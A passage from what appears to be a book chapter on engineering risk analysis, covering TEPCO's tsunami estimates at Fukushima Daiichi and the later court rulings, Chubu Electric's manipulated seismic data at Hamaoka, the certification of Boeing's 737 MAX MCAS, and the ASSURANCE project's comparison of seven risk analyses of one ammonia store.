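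Muto asked for more information and in July decided to have the JSCE study the question before TEPCO built anything. TEPCO expected the study to run until about 2012 and a new method to follow in 2013, and it took no precautions in the meantime. At the time of the June meeting, the engineers were working towards a final report to NISA in June 2009, but by the time of the accident the tsunami part was not due until 2016.

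A second trial calculation used Satake's models of the Jogan earthquake and gave heights of 8.7 to 9.2 m, far above the pumps but below the reactor buildings. TEPCO's *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources*, a chronology from August 2011, indicates that the company discussed the Jogan research with NISA in 2009. As a justice of the Supreme Court of Japan (2025) noted, TEPCO did not report the 15.7 m result to the state until 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

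### The wave that came

| Year | Basis | Height at the waterfront (m) | Highest water on the site (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Tide record of the 1960 Chilean tsunami | 3.1 | Not calculated |
| 2002 | JSCE method | 5.7 | Below the 10 m ground |
| 2007 | Disaster plans of two prefectures | 4.7 to about 5 | Below the 10 m ground |
| 2008 | 1896 earthquake, moved to the trench off Fukushima | 8.4–10.2 | 15.7 |
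| 2008 | Jogan earthquake of 869 | 8.7–9.2 | Below the 10 m ground |
| 2009 | JSCE method with new seabed and tide data | 6.1 | Below the 10 m ground |
| 2011 | The actual tsunami | 13.1 | 15.5 |

The close match between 15.7 m and 15.5 m is partly luck. The 2008 model assumed a magnitude 8.3 earthquake, and the 2011 earthquake had about eleven times the seismic moment, a standard measure of an earthquake's size. In the model, the water in front of Units 1 to 4 peaked at 9.3 m, just below the 10 m ground level, and the site flooded from its ends. In 2011 the sea covered all of the 10 m ground. If TEPCO had built walls only where the 2008 calculation showed flooding, it might have left the front of the plant unprotected.

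Still, the calculation correctly showed that water could reach the reactor buildings, which was the most important point. The 10 m level was what safety engineers call a cliff edge, a threshold beyond which slightly worse conditions have much worse consequences. A tsunami of 9.9 m would have flooded the pumps by the sea, which was serious enough. The actual tsunami exceeded 10 m, and water entered the turbine buildings through openings that were not watertight and filled the lower floors, where it reached generators, batteries and switchgear. The plant had already lost its outside power lines. The flood then disabled twelve of its thirteen emergency diesel generators, leaving only one to power Units 5 and 6.

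Most of the reactors had two generators each, but a flood in the basement was likely to disable both, along with those of neighbouring reactors. This was a common-cause failure, like the shared power supply in the cockpit display example. The chance of the plant losing power was therefore at least about as high as the chance of the sea rising above 10 m, however reliable the generators were. The IAEA adds that most safety assessments had counted equipment shared between reactors as extra backup, because they assumed that an emergency would affect only one reactor at a time.

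Earthquake protection fails more gradually. The shaking on 11 March also exceeded some of the plant's design values, but it had no significant consequences because the designers had left large margins. Synolakis and Kânoğlu cite a standard safety factor of 1.5 for ground motion and ask why TEPCO had no similar margin for tsunami heights, which were much less certain.

### Whether TEPCO could have prevented it

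Synolakis and Kânoğlu argue that almost any experienced tsunami engineer would have seen the problem. Seismologists had long suggested that the largest known earthquake could recur anywhere along a subduction zone such as the Japan Trench. After the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, some argued that any such zone could produce a magnitude 9 earthquake. Synolakis and Kânoğlu also find it inconceivable that neighbouring plants had different design earthquakes.

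They are most critical of a study that TEPCO presented in November 2010, which again arrived at 5.7 m, a 4.4 m tsunami plus 1.3 m of tide. In that study, a magnitude 9.5 earthquake in Chile and a 7.5 just offshore produced almost the same height, which they think should have raised questions. TEPCO also appeared to treat the height at the shoreline as the limit of the flooding, as if the sea rose like water in a bath, but a long wave can climb a vertical wall to more than twice its incoming height.

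Their practical argument is harder to rebut because it does not depend on which earthquake model was correct. They estimate that TEPCO could have moved the generators 6 m higher for hundreds of thousands of dollars, but do not show how they got that figure. If the tsunami had torn the cables, they say, staff could have restored power within hours. By their timeline, that would have been soon enough to prevent core damage in Units 2 and 3, where it began at least 36 hours after the power failed. It might have been too late for Unit 1, where damage began after 4 to 7 hours. The National Research Council lists similar measures, such as raised generators and sealed doorways. It cautions that these might not have been enough, but thinks they could have given the operators more time.

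At the Tokai plant, 100 km to the south, the operator had built a higher wall around its seawater pumps in response to a new tsunami estimate from the local prefecture. Workers finished the wall two days before the tsunami, and two of the plant's three generators survived.

TEPCO's defence is that the science was unsettled. It told the National Research Council that there was no record of a magnitude 8 earthquake off Fukushima, that neither the JSCE nor government agencies assumed a large tsunami source there, and that nobody had determined the source of the Jogan tsunami. This was largely true. The government's Central Disaster Management Council had considered the Headquarters' view and decided not to use it in planning, and Japanese seismologists did not think a magnitude 9 earthquake in the trench was credible.

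TEPCO had acted quickly on other hazards. After an earthquake hit another of its plants in 2007, it gave Fukushima Daiichi an earthquake-resistant emergency centre and a fire-suppression system that could also inject water into the reactors. Both helped during the 2011 accident. The National Research Council called the company's lack of urgency about the 2008 results "puzzling".

### What the courts decided

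Two rulings in 2025 cleared TEPCO's former executives of liability, one in a criminal case and the other in a civil one.

In March the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of Muto and his superior, Ichiro Takekuro, on charges of negligence causing death and injury. The prosecution had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the executives could have foreseen a realistic possibility of a tsunami above 10 m. The lawyers acting as prosecutors did not claim that TEPCO could have finished its defences in time, so the case also depended on whether the executives should have shut the plant down. The lower court had reasoned that such a drastic step requires strong grounds, especially for a company with a legal duty to supply electricity. The Supreme Court found it reasonable to conclude that the 2002 assessment did not provide those grounds, because its confidence grades were low and official bodies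 had made limited use of it.

Justice Koichi Kusano agreed with the verdict but suggested that a different charge might have been possible. In his view, TEPCO had a duty to report the 15.7 m result promptly but failed to do so for more than two years and ten months. If it had reported promptly, the government could have ordered protective measures. Each reactor had to stop for inspection at least every 13 months and could not restart until it met the technical standards, so the threatened reactors might all have been shut down by March 2011. Kusano acknowledged that it was unclear whether the government would have issued the order. He relied on a law that let the minister order changes to a plant or suspend its use, whereas the IAEA had understood from Japanese reports that the regulator could not impose new requirements.

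The civil case concerned the directors' duty of care to TEPCO. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13.3 trillion yen. The court found that the 2002 assessment had "a considerable scientific reliability" and called Muto's decision to delay precautions "unforgivable", according to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022).

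The Tokyo High Court reversed this in June 2025. It weighed the scale of a nuclear disaster against the importance of supplying electricity, given what people knew at the time, to decide whether a dangerous tsunami was foreseeable enough to oblige the directors to act. Nuclear Engineering International reported the presiding judge's view that TEPCO should have respected the assessment, but that the assessment did not give the company enough reason to start construction work quickly. The shareholders' lawyer said he would appeal.

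Sources also disagree about how close TEPCO came to acting. *News Watch*, published by CNIC, a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, states that the company's executive committee had approved the measures that the defendants later delayed. The High Court found that tsunamis were not on that committee's agenda. It also found that those at an earlier meeting with TEPCO's president, in February 2008, heard a preliminary estimate of at least 7.7 m but decided nothing.

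The state has avoided liability mainly on the separate question of whether it could have prevented the accident. The Supreme Court ruled in its favour by three votes to one in June 2022, and JAIF, the nuclear industry's association, expected the decision to affect about thirty similar cases. According to a summary by Japan's Ministry of Justice, the Tokyo High Court held in January 2024 that, even if the tsunami was foreseeable, nobody had shown that a government order would have prevented the accident.

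To win a conviction, a prosecutor must show that a tsunami above 10 m was a realistic possibility, while an operator who says that a plant is safe must show that such a tsunami is extremely rare. On the evidence available in 2008, both could have failed. The acquittals are therefore consistent with the engineers' warning that TEPCO had not justified its design height. In that warning, the engineers also identified the missing earthquake source and the ground that would flood.

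### Manipulated earthquake data at Hamaoka

Engineers can also choose their inputs dishonestly. Chubu Electric's Hamaoka plant is on a coast where seismologists expect a very large earthquake. In 2014 and 2015, the company applied for the reviews it needed to restart two reactors there under the stricter rules that followed Fukushima. It told the new regulator that it had generated 20 sets of simulated seismic waves and selected the one closest to the average.

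In September 2026 a committee of outside lawyers confirmed that this was false. Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) reported that employees had picked the wave they wanted, then selected the other 19 to make it look average. The committee found improper practices in at least 208 of the 225 suspect assessments. According to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026), staff had felt pressure from senior management to manipulate the data. Chubu's president and chairperson announced their resignations, and the company said it would withdraw its applications.

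The individual simulations may all have been correct. A reviewer who recalculated the average of the 20 waves would have got the same answer as Chubu. To discover the manipulation, the reviewer would have needed to see the waves the company left out.

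## Boeing 737 MAX: how MCAS was classified and approved

Boeing's analysts identified the hazard that destroyed two 737 MAX airliners, tested it on pilots in a simulator and gave it a severity class. AECL, by contrast, had left software errors out of its fault tree, and TEPCO had left an earthquake out of its tsunami calculation. Boeing's severity class was too low because it depended on how quickly the analysts expected pilots to respond.

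On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157. On both flights a false sensor reading caused a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to push the nose down repeatedly. Much of what the public knows about how MCAS was approved comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The report argues a case against both Boeing and the FAA, but it quotes internal documents at length.

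### What MCAS did

In 2011, facing a more fuel-efficient rival from Airbus, Boeing chose to put larger engines on the existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The 737 sits close to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the engines higher and further forward. In that position, they tended to push the nose up further when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was already high. If that angle grows too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. In one high-speed turn that the FAA requires as a test, pilots also felt the control column slacken as they pulled it back, although the rules demand a smooth response.

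Boeing first considered small metal vanes on the wings, which did not solve the problem, and then added MCAS. It moved the horizontal stabilizer, an adjustable surface at the tail that pitches the aircraft up or down. According to the NTSB, it worked as follows:

1. MCAS could act only while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted.
2. If the measured angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS moved the stabilizer to lower the nose.
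3. Once the angle fell below the threshold, MCAS moved the stabilizer back.
4. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the measured angle was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS lowered the nose again.

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS read only one on each flight, alternating between left and right. If that sensor stuck at a high reading, the third step never happened and the fourth could repeat indefinitely. Each command moved the stabilizer a further increment from its current position.

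In the original design, MCAS activated only at high speed and under unusually strong acceleration, and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

The MCAS that Boeing had already built for the US Air Force's KC-46 tanker had more safeguards. It used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and let pilots override it by pulling back on the control column.

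### Why one sensor was enough

Boeing rated unintended MCAS operation in normal flight as "major", the middle of the five severity classes. Failures in this class are permitted about once per 100,000 flight hours, a target that a single sensor could plausibly meet.

A "hazardous" rating would have required Boeing to meet a stricter target and analyze causes in detail, and a "catastrophic" rating would have ruled out relying on a single sensor. The House committee notes that Boeing's rating did not require a second sensor.

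Boeing later explained the rating to the NTSB by saying that it expected pilots to notice the turning trim wheel, the change in flight path or the heavier control column. They could then level the aircraft with the column or the trim switches. If the stabilizer kept moving, they would recognise a runaway stabilizer, a familiar emergency in which the motor drives the stabilizer towards its limit, and would cut the motor's power with two switches.

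The failure would therefore cause a few seconds of extra work if the pilots responded promptly, but it could destroy the aircraft if they did not. When Boeing classified the failure's severity, it assumed a prompt response, as FAA guidance allowed.

After the March 2016 redesign, pilots tried the new version in a motion simulator and Boeing kept the "major" rating. Boeing told the FAA in December 2018 that it had finished its study of single and multiple faults before the redesign and had not repeated it. Boeing's hazard table still listed the earlier limits on how far MCAS could move the stabilizer.

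### What the simulator left out

To test the hazard, Boeing's engineers moved the simulator's stabilizer at the same speed and for as long as MCAS would have. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and saw the nose drop. Boeing did not simulate the faulty sensor, because it wanted to measure the pilots' response regardless of the cause.

This is a reasonable way to test a hazard if its cause has no other effects in the cockpit, but a false angle-of-attack reading has several. On both accident flights, the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started around takeoff. The captain's airspeed and altitude readings also disagreed with the first officer's, which set off further alerts. Pilots normally lower the nose to recover from a stall, but these pilots had to keep it up.

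The sensor was therefore a common cause, because it both triggered the dangerous movement and distracted the pilots, who were the safeguard against it. Pilots who respond well when a moving stabilizer is the only problem may respond much worse when they also have to work out which instruments to trust.

The 737 MAX should also have alerted pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Boeing had intended this alert to be standard equipment, but it worked only on aircraft whose buyers had paid for an optional display, fewer than 20% of the fleet.

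### Three flights

The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft to Jakarta. A mechanic had just installed a replacement angle-of-attack sensor that read about 20 degrees higher than the one on the other side. MCAS lowered the nose several times, and the pilots raised it again each time. A third pilot, riding in the cockpit as a passenger, recognised the problem, and the captain cut power to the stabilizer motor. When he restored power, the problem returned, so he cut it again and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

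The next crew had no third pilot and did not know how the previous crew had solved the problem. MCAS lowered the nose more than 20 times in about six minutes. The pilots kept countering it with the trim switches but did not fully reverse the last few movements.

On the Ethiopian flight, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right sensor's. The captain only partly reversed the first MCAS movement. After the second, the crew cut electric power to the stabilizer, as the procedure required, but the aircraft was still out of trim and they had to keep pulling on the column to hold it level. About half a minute before impact, the stabilizer responded to two brief electrical commands from the pilots, which suggests they had restored the power. Five seconds later, MCAS activated again and the aircraft dived.

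The NTSB lists four assumptions that Boeing made about pilots when it assessed flight-control hazards on any of its models:

| Boeing's assumption | Basis in FAA rules or guidance | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots readily recognise an uncommanded movement and can override it with the normal controls, without a special procedure | A regulation on automatic control systems | No crew used the runaway-stabilizer procedure at the first movement |
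| Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength | The same regulation | In a simulator, Indonesian investigators found the column "too heavy" to move after two unopposed activations |
| Pilots immediately relieve the force on the column by re-trimming | The FAA's flight-test guide, almost word for word | The Ethiopian captain reversed only part of the first movement, and the second Lion Air crew fell behind at the end |
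| Pilots follow the procedures they have memorised | General guidance that analysts may assume correct crew action | The first Lion Air crew cut the power after several movements, the second did not, and the Ethiopian crew did but apparently restored it |

The regulation behind the first two assumptions requires the manufacturer to design a system whose failures pilots can counter without exceptional skill. Boeing also used it to predict what pilots would do. The general guidance depends partly on the manufacturer showing that the controls and warnings minimise crew errors.

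The expected response time also came from the FAA, whose guidance presumes that pilots will deal with a runaway stabilizer within about four seconds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, in which the FAA and other countries' regulators examined the certification, found no studies supporting the FAA's figures for recognition and reaction times. The House committee quotes the review's conclusion that pilots in real accidents may take "significantly longer". The committee also cites a 2016 dissertation that found pilots need 30 to 60 seconds to recover their full mental abilities after being startled.

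Much of the error therefore came from the guidance Boeing followed, and other manufacturers may have made the same error. The NTSB asked the FAA to have all makers of American airliners check their safety assessments for it.

### The ten-second result

Boeing had evidence against the four-second figure from the start of the programme. In November 2012 an engineer described simulator sessions in which the stabilizer ran away during a tight turn. One test pilot reacted in about four seconds, with the help of teamwork in the cockpit. Another took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic", because by then nobody could stop the aircraft from gaining too much speed. The engineer asked colleagues whether training would make pilots quick enough to justify a "hazardous" rating, or whether they should "step up to catastrophic".

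Boeing settled on "hazardous" for that manoeuvre, on the condition that pilots were trained to recognise the runaway and worked as a team. It recorded the ten-second result in six versions of an internal document between 2015 and 2018, but could find no record of having shown any of them to the FAA. At least four of the Boeing employees authorised to do certification work on the FAA's behalf had prepared, reviewed, approved or received these versions. Michael Teal, the chief engineer of the MAX programme, told the House committee that he learned of the result only in 2020. He also did not know when he approved MCAS that it relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

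Teal said he had always known that a runaway stabilizer would be catastrophic if the pilots did not intervene. That was common knowledge, but the test also gave some indication of how often pilots might fail to intervene in time. Two pilots are too few to estimate a rate, but if 99% of pilots react in time, a pair will include a slow one only about 2% of the time. The comparison is loose because the sessions involved a tight turn and the weaker, high-speed version of MCAS. However, the sessions also lacked the alerts a faulty sensor would have set off.

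### The engineers' questions

In December 2015 one of Boeing's authorised employees asked, "Are we vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures"? The employee had good reason to ask, because these sensors stick out near the nose, where birds and airport equipment hit them. CNN later counted at least 216 reports since 2004 of sensors that had failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment.

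The question came up again in June 2016, after a test pilot found MCAS undoing his attempts to trim the aircraft:

- **A faulty sensor:** an engineer asked what would happen if the angle reading was wrong. A colleague replied that MCAS "shuts down immediately", which was untrue.
- **Repeated activation:** another engineer asked whether the test pilot's difficulty was a safety issue. A colleague thought not, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim".
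- **A meeting on 22 June:** the participants considered a sensor stuck at a high reading and saw no need for a redesign. They reasoned that other systems, such as the stick shaker, would also react, and that MCAS was "small in comparison".

The participants at that meeting therefore knew that a bad sensor would set off the stick shaker, which the simulator tests had left out. They treated the shaker as a reason to worry less about MCAS, but did not test how the two together would affect a crew. Boeing's December 2018 presentation to the FAA described false data from a single sensor as "identified and not analyzed", on the basis of engineering judgment.

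Several of Boeing's engineers had identified the fault, the repeated activation and the eventual result. They raised these as questions rather than formal objections, and each time someone gave a confident answer. One simulator session with a false sensor reading would have tested all of those answers.

### What the FAA knew

Boeing told the FAA about MCAS. Boeing says it described the system as new, repeatedly disclosed its extension to low speeds, and demonstrated the extended version to FAA staff on test flights. Its employees had worried about how much attention MCAS would attract. Boeing wanted 737 pilots to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. According to the minutes of a 2013 meeting, there could be a "greater certification and training impact" if Boeing emphasised that the function was new. The employees agreed to present MCAS to outsiders as an addition to the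 existing speed trim system, which was technically accurate.

On 30 March 2016 the programme's leaders approved the more powerful MCAS. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and an FAA official who did not know about the redesign agreed. The House committee could not establish whether the chief technical pilot knew about the redesign.

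The Joint Authorities panel found that separate groups within the FAA had each received only fragments of information about MCAS. Boeing had not updated the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to cover the low-speed extension. The panel thought that FAA engineers would probably have required an issue paper, a document for working through an unusual certification question, if they had known the details. They wrote 88 issue papers for the MAX, but none about MCAS. The FAA had also retained approval of the stabilizer safety analysis, but delegated it to Boeing in December 2016.

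An unfinished FAA review after the Lion Air crash found gaps in what Boeing had provided but no breach of the regulations. The committee treats this as proof that the regulations were inadequate. It also shows that a finding of compliance is weak evidence of safety when the rules let the manufacturer assume that pilots will respond correctly.

### The December 2018 estimate

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond to a false angle-of-attack reading. The emergency directive described the repeated nose-down movements but did not mention MCAS. On 3 December FAA staff predicted more than 15 further fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, with over 2,900 deaths, if pilots had the directive but Boeing never corrected MCAS. According to FlightGlobal (2019), they assumed that the fleet would have 4,800 aircraft and that 1% of crews would fail to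 carry out the directive.

The FAA let the MAX keep flying, and the second crash came three months later. The estimate implies a small probability of a crash in so short a time:

- **Life of the fleet:** 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years each make 144,000 aircraft-years.
- **Between the two crashes:** the fleet grew from about 237 aircraft to 387, an average of 312. Over 132 days that makes about 113 aircraft-years.
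- **Expected crashes:** 15 × 113 / 144,000 ≈ 0.012.

Assuming the same risk in every aircraft-year, the chance of another crash in that period was therefore about 1%, or nearly 2% if the aircraft averaged only 20 years of service. The House committee describes the estimate as one crash every two years, but that rate is for a fleet of 4,800, about fifteen times as many aircraft as were flying. It would imply a chance of about 17% over the same 132 days.

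If the FAA got its estimate of 15 crashes by multiplying the number of sensor faults by the 1% of crews who would mishandle them, it assumed 1,500 faults, or one every 96 aircraft-years. At that rate, about 1.2 faults would be expected between the crashes, and one is known. The assumed fault rate fits what happened, but one fault is weak evidence, and the crash estimate depends mainly on the 1%.

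If each aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year, which is typical for an airliner, 1,500 faults amount to about 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ per flight hour. A single sensor that fails this often meets the target for a major failure, but its failure rate is 35 times the target for a hazardous one. Even if 99 crews in 100 responded correctly, the predicted crash rate would be 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, which is 35 times the target for a catastrophic failure in a new aircraft.

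The FAA accepted this risk as temporary. Stephen Dickson, who became its administrator in August 2019, said the estimate was meant to help decide how soon Boeing had to fix MCAS. Boeing said its own analysis agreed with the FAA's. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019. Assuming deliveries continued at the same pace, the estimate implied about a 3% chance of a crash before then.

Peter DeFazio, who chaired the committee, called the assumption about crews "tragically wrong", according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). The second crash alone cannot prove the assumption wrong, because events with a 1% chance sometimes happen. The FAA makes such estimates regularly. If a hundred of them each correctly gave a 1% chance of a crash, there would be a 63% chance of at least one crash, and people would focus on that case.

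The crash is still strong evidence against the FAA's figure. The chance of a crash between October and March was 1.2% if that figure was right, and about 44% if half of all crews would fail. Someone who had been 90% confident in the FAA's figure, and had given the other 10% to the alternative, should be about 19% confident in it after the crash. Someone who started out 99.9% confident would still be about 96% confident.

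Evidence available to the FAA in December 2018 counts more directly against the assumed 1% failure rate. Two crews had faced the fault; one had crashed, and the other had needed help from a third pilot. Neither crew had seen the directive, so the FAA was relying on a written warning to raise the success rate to 99%, and it had not tested that assumption either.

### Maintenance and crews

The pilots and mechanics made mistakes too. A repair shop in Florida had miscalibrated the Lion Air sensor, and the FAA later revoked the shop's certificate. Indonesian investigators could not confirm that the mechanic who installed the sensor had tested it properly, and found that photographs he offered as proof showed a different aircraft. The FAA (2020) notes that the standard installation test would have detected the miscalibration. The captain who landed safely on 28 October reported several warnings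 but did not mention that he had cut power to the stabilizer, information that might have helped the next crew.

The argument about the crew is stronger for the Ethiopian flight, which came four months after the directive. The captain had reportedly not trained on the airline's MAX simulator, and the first officer had only 207 hours on the 737. In late 2022 comments on Ethiopia's final accident report, the NTSB agreed that MCAS was a cause but maintained that the crew could have recovered the aircraft by following existing procedures. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, similarly defended the original design, telling the House committee that pilots are part of the system and that the FAA relies on them "to do certain things".

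Investigators acknowledged these mistakes. The Indonesian report criticises maintenance but also finds that relying on one sensor made the flight controls vulnerable to a single failure. It adds that pilots who had never heard of MCAS could have mistaken its movements for those of the speed trim system. The NTSB said in 2019 that an aircraft's design should limit the consequences of any human error. Inexperience is a poor explanation for the Lion Air crash, because the captain had more than 5,100 hours on the 737 and the first officer more than 4,200.

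These arguments bear on who was to blame, but they do little to justify the hazard analysis, because analysts are supposed to expect some badly repaired sensors and some slow crews. Better maintenance might have prevented the Lion Air crash, and a better response might have prevented either crash. Comparing the two sensors would very probably have prevented both crashes, because their readings differed by 20 degrees on one flight and 59 on the other.

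### What changed

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX in March 2019. The FAA let it return to service in November 2020, after Boeing had changed MCAS to compare readings from both angle-of-attack sensors, act only once each time the angle rises too high, and always leave the pilots enough control to raise the nose with the column. Boeing also made the sensor-disagreement alert work on every aircraft, and airlines had to test both sensors before flying the MAX again.

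The FAA also stopped relying on a quick response from the crew. It now required the aircraft to remain safe after any foreseeable stabilizer failure, however long the pilots took to start the procedure. When Boeing and the FAA reviewed the whole system under this rule, they found another fault that was extremely unlikely but that only a timely response could have contained. Boeing added a monitor that detects the fault and stops the stabilizer. Like the hardware interlocks that AECL belatedly added to the Therac-25, the new rule works even if analysts misjudge human or software reliability.

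In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will behave before it delegates decisions about critical design features. It must also approve the individual manufacturer employees who act on its behalf.

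The act also barred the FAA from approving an airliner after December 2022 unless it had a modern system for prioritising cockpit alerts. Two further versions, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, were not ready by then. Congress exempted them on the condition that Boeing add an enhanced angle-of-attack system, which checks the two sensors against a third value calculated from other flight data, and a way for pilots to silence a false stick shaker. Airlines must also retrofit MAX aircraft already in service with both features within three years after the FAA certifies the MAX 10.

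## Two controlled tests of analysts' judgment

Investigators studied the Therac-25, Fukushima Daiichi and the 737 MAX because they failed. These cases show how analysts can go wrong but not how often, since nobody examines the analyses of safe systems as closely. Researchers can learn more by giving several teams the same problem and comparing their answers, or by asking teams to predict events and checking the predictions.

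Comparing analysts' answers measures reliability, which here means whether different analysts reach similar conclusions, and checking their predictions measures validity, or whether those conclusions are right. Analysts can agree and all be wrong, for instance if they take a failure rate from the same faulty handbook. If they disagree, at least one must be wrong, and when two estimates of a frequency differ by a factor of 100, at least one must be off by a factor of 10 or more.

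The European ASSURANCE project tested the reliability of risk analyses for a chemical plant. An international study of nuclear operators mainly tested validity, and a smaller American study then tested both reliability and validity. Hendrickson, Forester and Lois had called for both kinds of test because methods for predicting human error differ so much in scope and underlying models.

### Seven analyses of one ammonia store

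Seven teams analysed the same ammonia store from 1998 to 2001, as Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) report in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*. The teams included Britain's safety regulator, the Dutch research institute TNO, the consultancy Det Norske Veritas and the University of Bologna. The store was part of a real fertiliser complex and had one refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes and ten pressurised tanks for 100 tonnes each. Ships, trucks and a pipeline supplied it.

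All the teams worked from the same documents, visited the site once and shared the answers to their questions. The coordinators disguised the site by changing its surroundings and weather. They also overstated the nearby population so that differences between the analyses would be clear.

Each team first searched for hazards in its own way. Some worked back from an accident to its causes, some started from component failures, and others went through the plant with checklists. Their lists differed substantially in detail, but all seven teams found the most important accidents, including every one that contributed to the risk outside the site.

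This is encouraging, but "all" means only the accidents that someone in the project thought of. If all seven teams had missed the same hazard, comparing their reports would not have revealed it. The project never published the teams' separate lists, so outsiders cannot check which lesser hazards each team missed. Lauridsen and colleagues also caution against applying the result to accident prevention, because the search methods differ greatly in how well they uncover hazards and the measures that would prevent them.

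### How often the accidents would happen

Six of the seven teams then estimated the yearly frequency of eleven accidents; the seventh did not use probabilities. After the first round, the coordinators found that some disagreements came from misunderstandings. One team had counted 10 metres of a pipe where another had counted 1,000, and only some teams had allowed for the hours when equipment stood idle. The coordinators settled these details and the teams recalculated.

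The table gives the highest estimate divided by the lowest for eight of the accidents.

| Accident | First round | After agreeing on details |
|---|---|---|
| A 10-inch refrigerated pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| A 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank breaks | 6,800 | 44 |
| The 8-inch supply pipe leaks badly | 42 | 26 |
| A pressurised tank bursts | 26 | 33 |
| A ship's tank ruptures | 250 | 250 |
| The ship unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1,400 | 620 |
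| The truck unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| A truck's tank bursts | 150 | 3,100 |

Across all eleven accidents, the median ratio fell from about 150 to 44. The first-round figures therefore overstate how much the analysts disagreed about engineering. But an ordinary risk analysis has only one team, so nobody would discover if that team had counted the wrong length of pipe.

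Lauridsen and colleagues describe the remaining spread as mostly one or two orders of magnitude, with the truck unloading arm as the exception. Their figures contain other exceptions, notably the ship unloading arm and the truck's tank. The spread for the truck's tank grew because one team raised its estimate more than 600-fold.

The truck unloading arm shows how a more thorough analysis can look like an error. Estimates of its failure rate ranged from once in about 480 years to once in 6.7 million years. The team with the highest rate had divided the accident into four causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves, a flange is defective, or someone connects the flanges badly. Published failure rates existed only for the first cause. The team guessed the other three, and those guesses made up nearly all of its total.

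Lauridsen and colleagues call this estimate exceptionally pessimistic, and without it the ratio would be 40. The guesses may well have been too high, but a truck driving off while connected is an obvious way to break an unloading arm, and an analyst who counts only causes with published rates could leave it out. Nobody knew the true frequency, so the project could not determine which team was closest, but at least one estimate was wrong by a factor of more than 100.

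### Agreement on the order

The six teams agreed much more closely on how the accidents ranked by likelihood. In the first round, all six ranked the bursting of a truck's tank as the least likely, and four ranked the failure of the ship unloading arm as the most likely. After the teams had agreed on the details, all six ranked the unloading arm first and four still ranked the truck's tank last.

Some of this agreement came from shared sources. Two teams gave the same frequency for the ship unloading arm, 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ per year, because both multiplied a rate of 6 × 10⁻⁵ per delivery by eight deliveries a year. Their agreement is weak evidence that 6 × 10⁻⁵ was right.

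The seventh team ranked accidents by how many independent faults each would require. It placed the truck accidents among the most likely and the failure of the ship unloading arm among the least likely, nearly the reverse of the other teams' order. Lauridsen and colleagues attribute this to counting safeguards without considering how reliable each one is. Two unreliable safeguards can both fail more often than one reliable safeguard does.

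### What the differences did to safety distances

Planners use such analyses to decide how close to a plant people may live. In France, they drew zones enclosing the area where a release could reach a given concentration. For a pressurised tank bursting in unfavourable weather, one team calculated that a concentration lethal to 1% of people would extend 570 metres, while another calculated 3,800 metres. If the zones are circles with these radii, they cover about 1 and 45 square kilometres.

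The teams used similar models of how gas spreads, but with different inputs. For the refrigerated tank, some took "catastrophic rupture" to mean that all the ammonia escaped at once. Others assumed that the outer concrete wall would hold the liquid, and one team assumed that only 40% of the roof would fail. For a spill from a ship, estimates of how much ammonia would evaporate ranged from 8% to 60%, and estimates of the lethal distance ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres.

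The Dutch system combined consequences with frequencies, and its results varied less at long range. For new plants, planners drew a line where a person present day and night would have a one-in-a-million chance per year of being killed. The five comparable analyses put this line at average distances ranging from 820 to 1,676 metres. For existing plants, the limit was one in 100,000, and the distance ranged from 125 to 1,310 metres. Lauridsen and colleagues conclude that the choice of analyst can matter more than the choice between these planning systems.

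A planner who receives only the 570-metre analysis has no reason to suspect that another competent team would estimate 3,800 metres. This bears on any claim that reviewers can tell good analyses from bad ones.

Yet all six teams that calculated probabilities agreed that the store was too dangerous for its invented surroundings. At a frequency of once in 100,000 years, their estimates of how many people an accident would affect ranged from 20 to 2,000, all above the Dutch limit of 10. If the limit had been 100, the teams would have disagreed about whether the store was acceptable. Large numerical errors therefore need not change the verdict if a plant is far enough over the limit, and the coordinators had made this more likely by placing many people close to the store.

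### Error ranges that were too narrow

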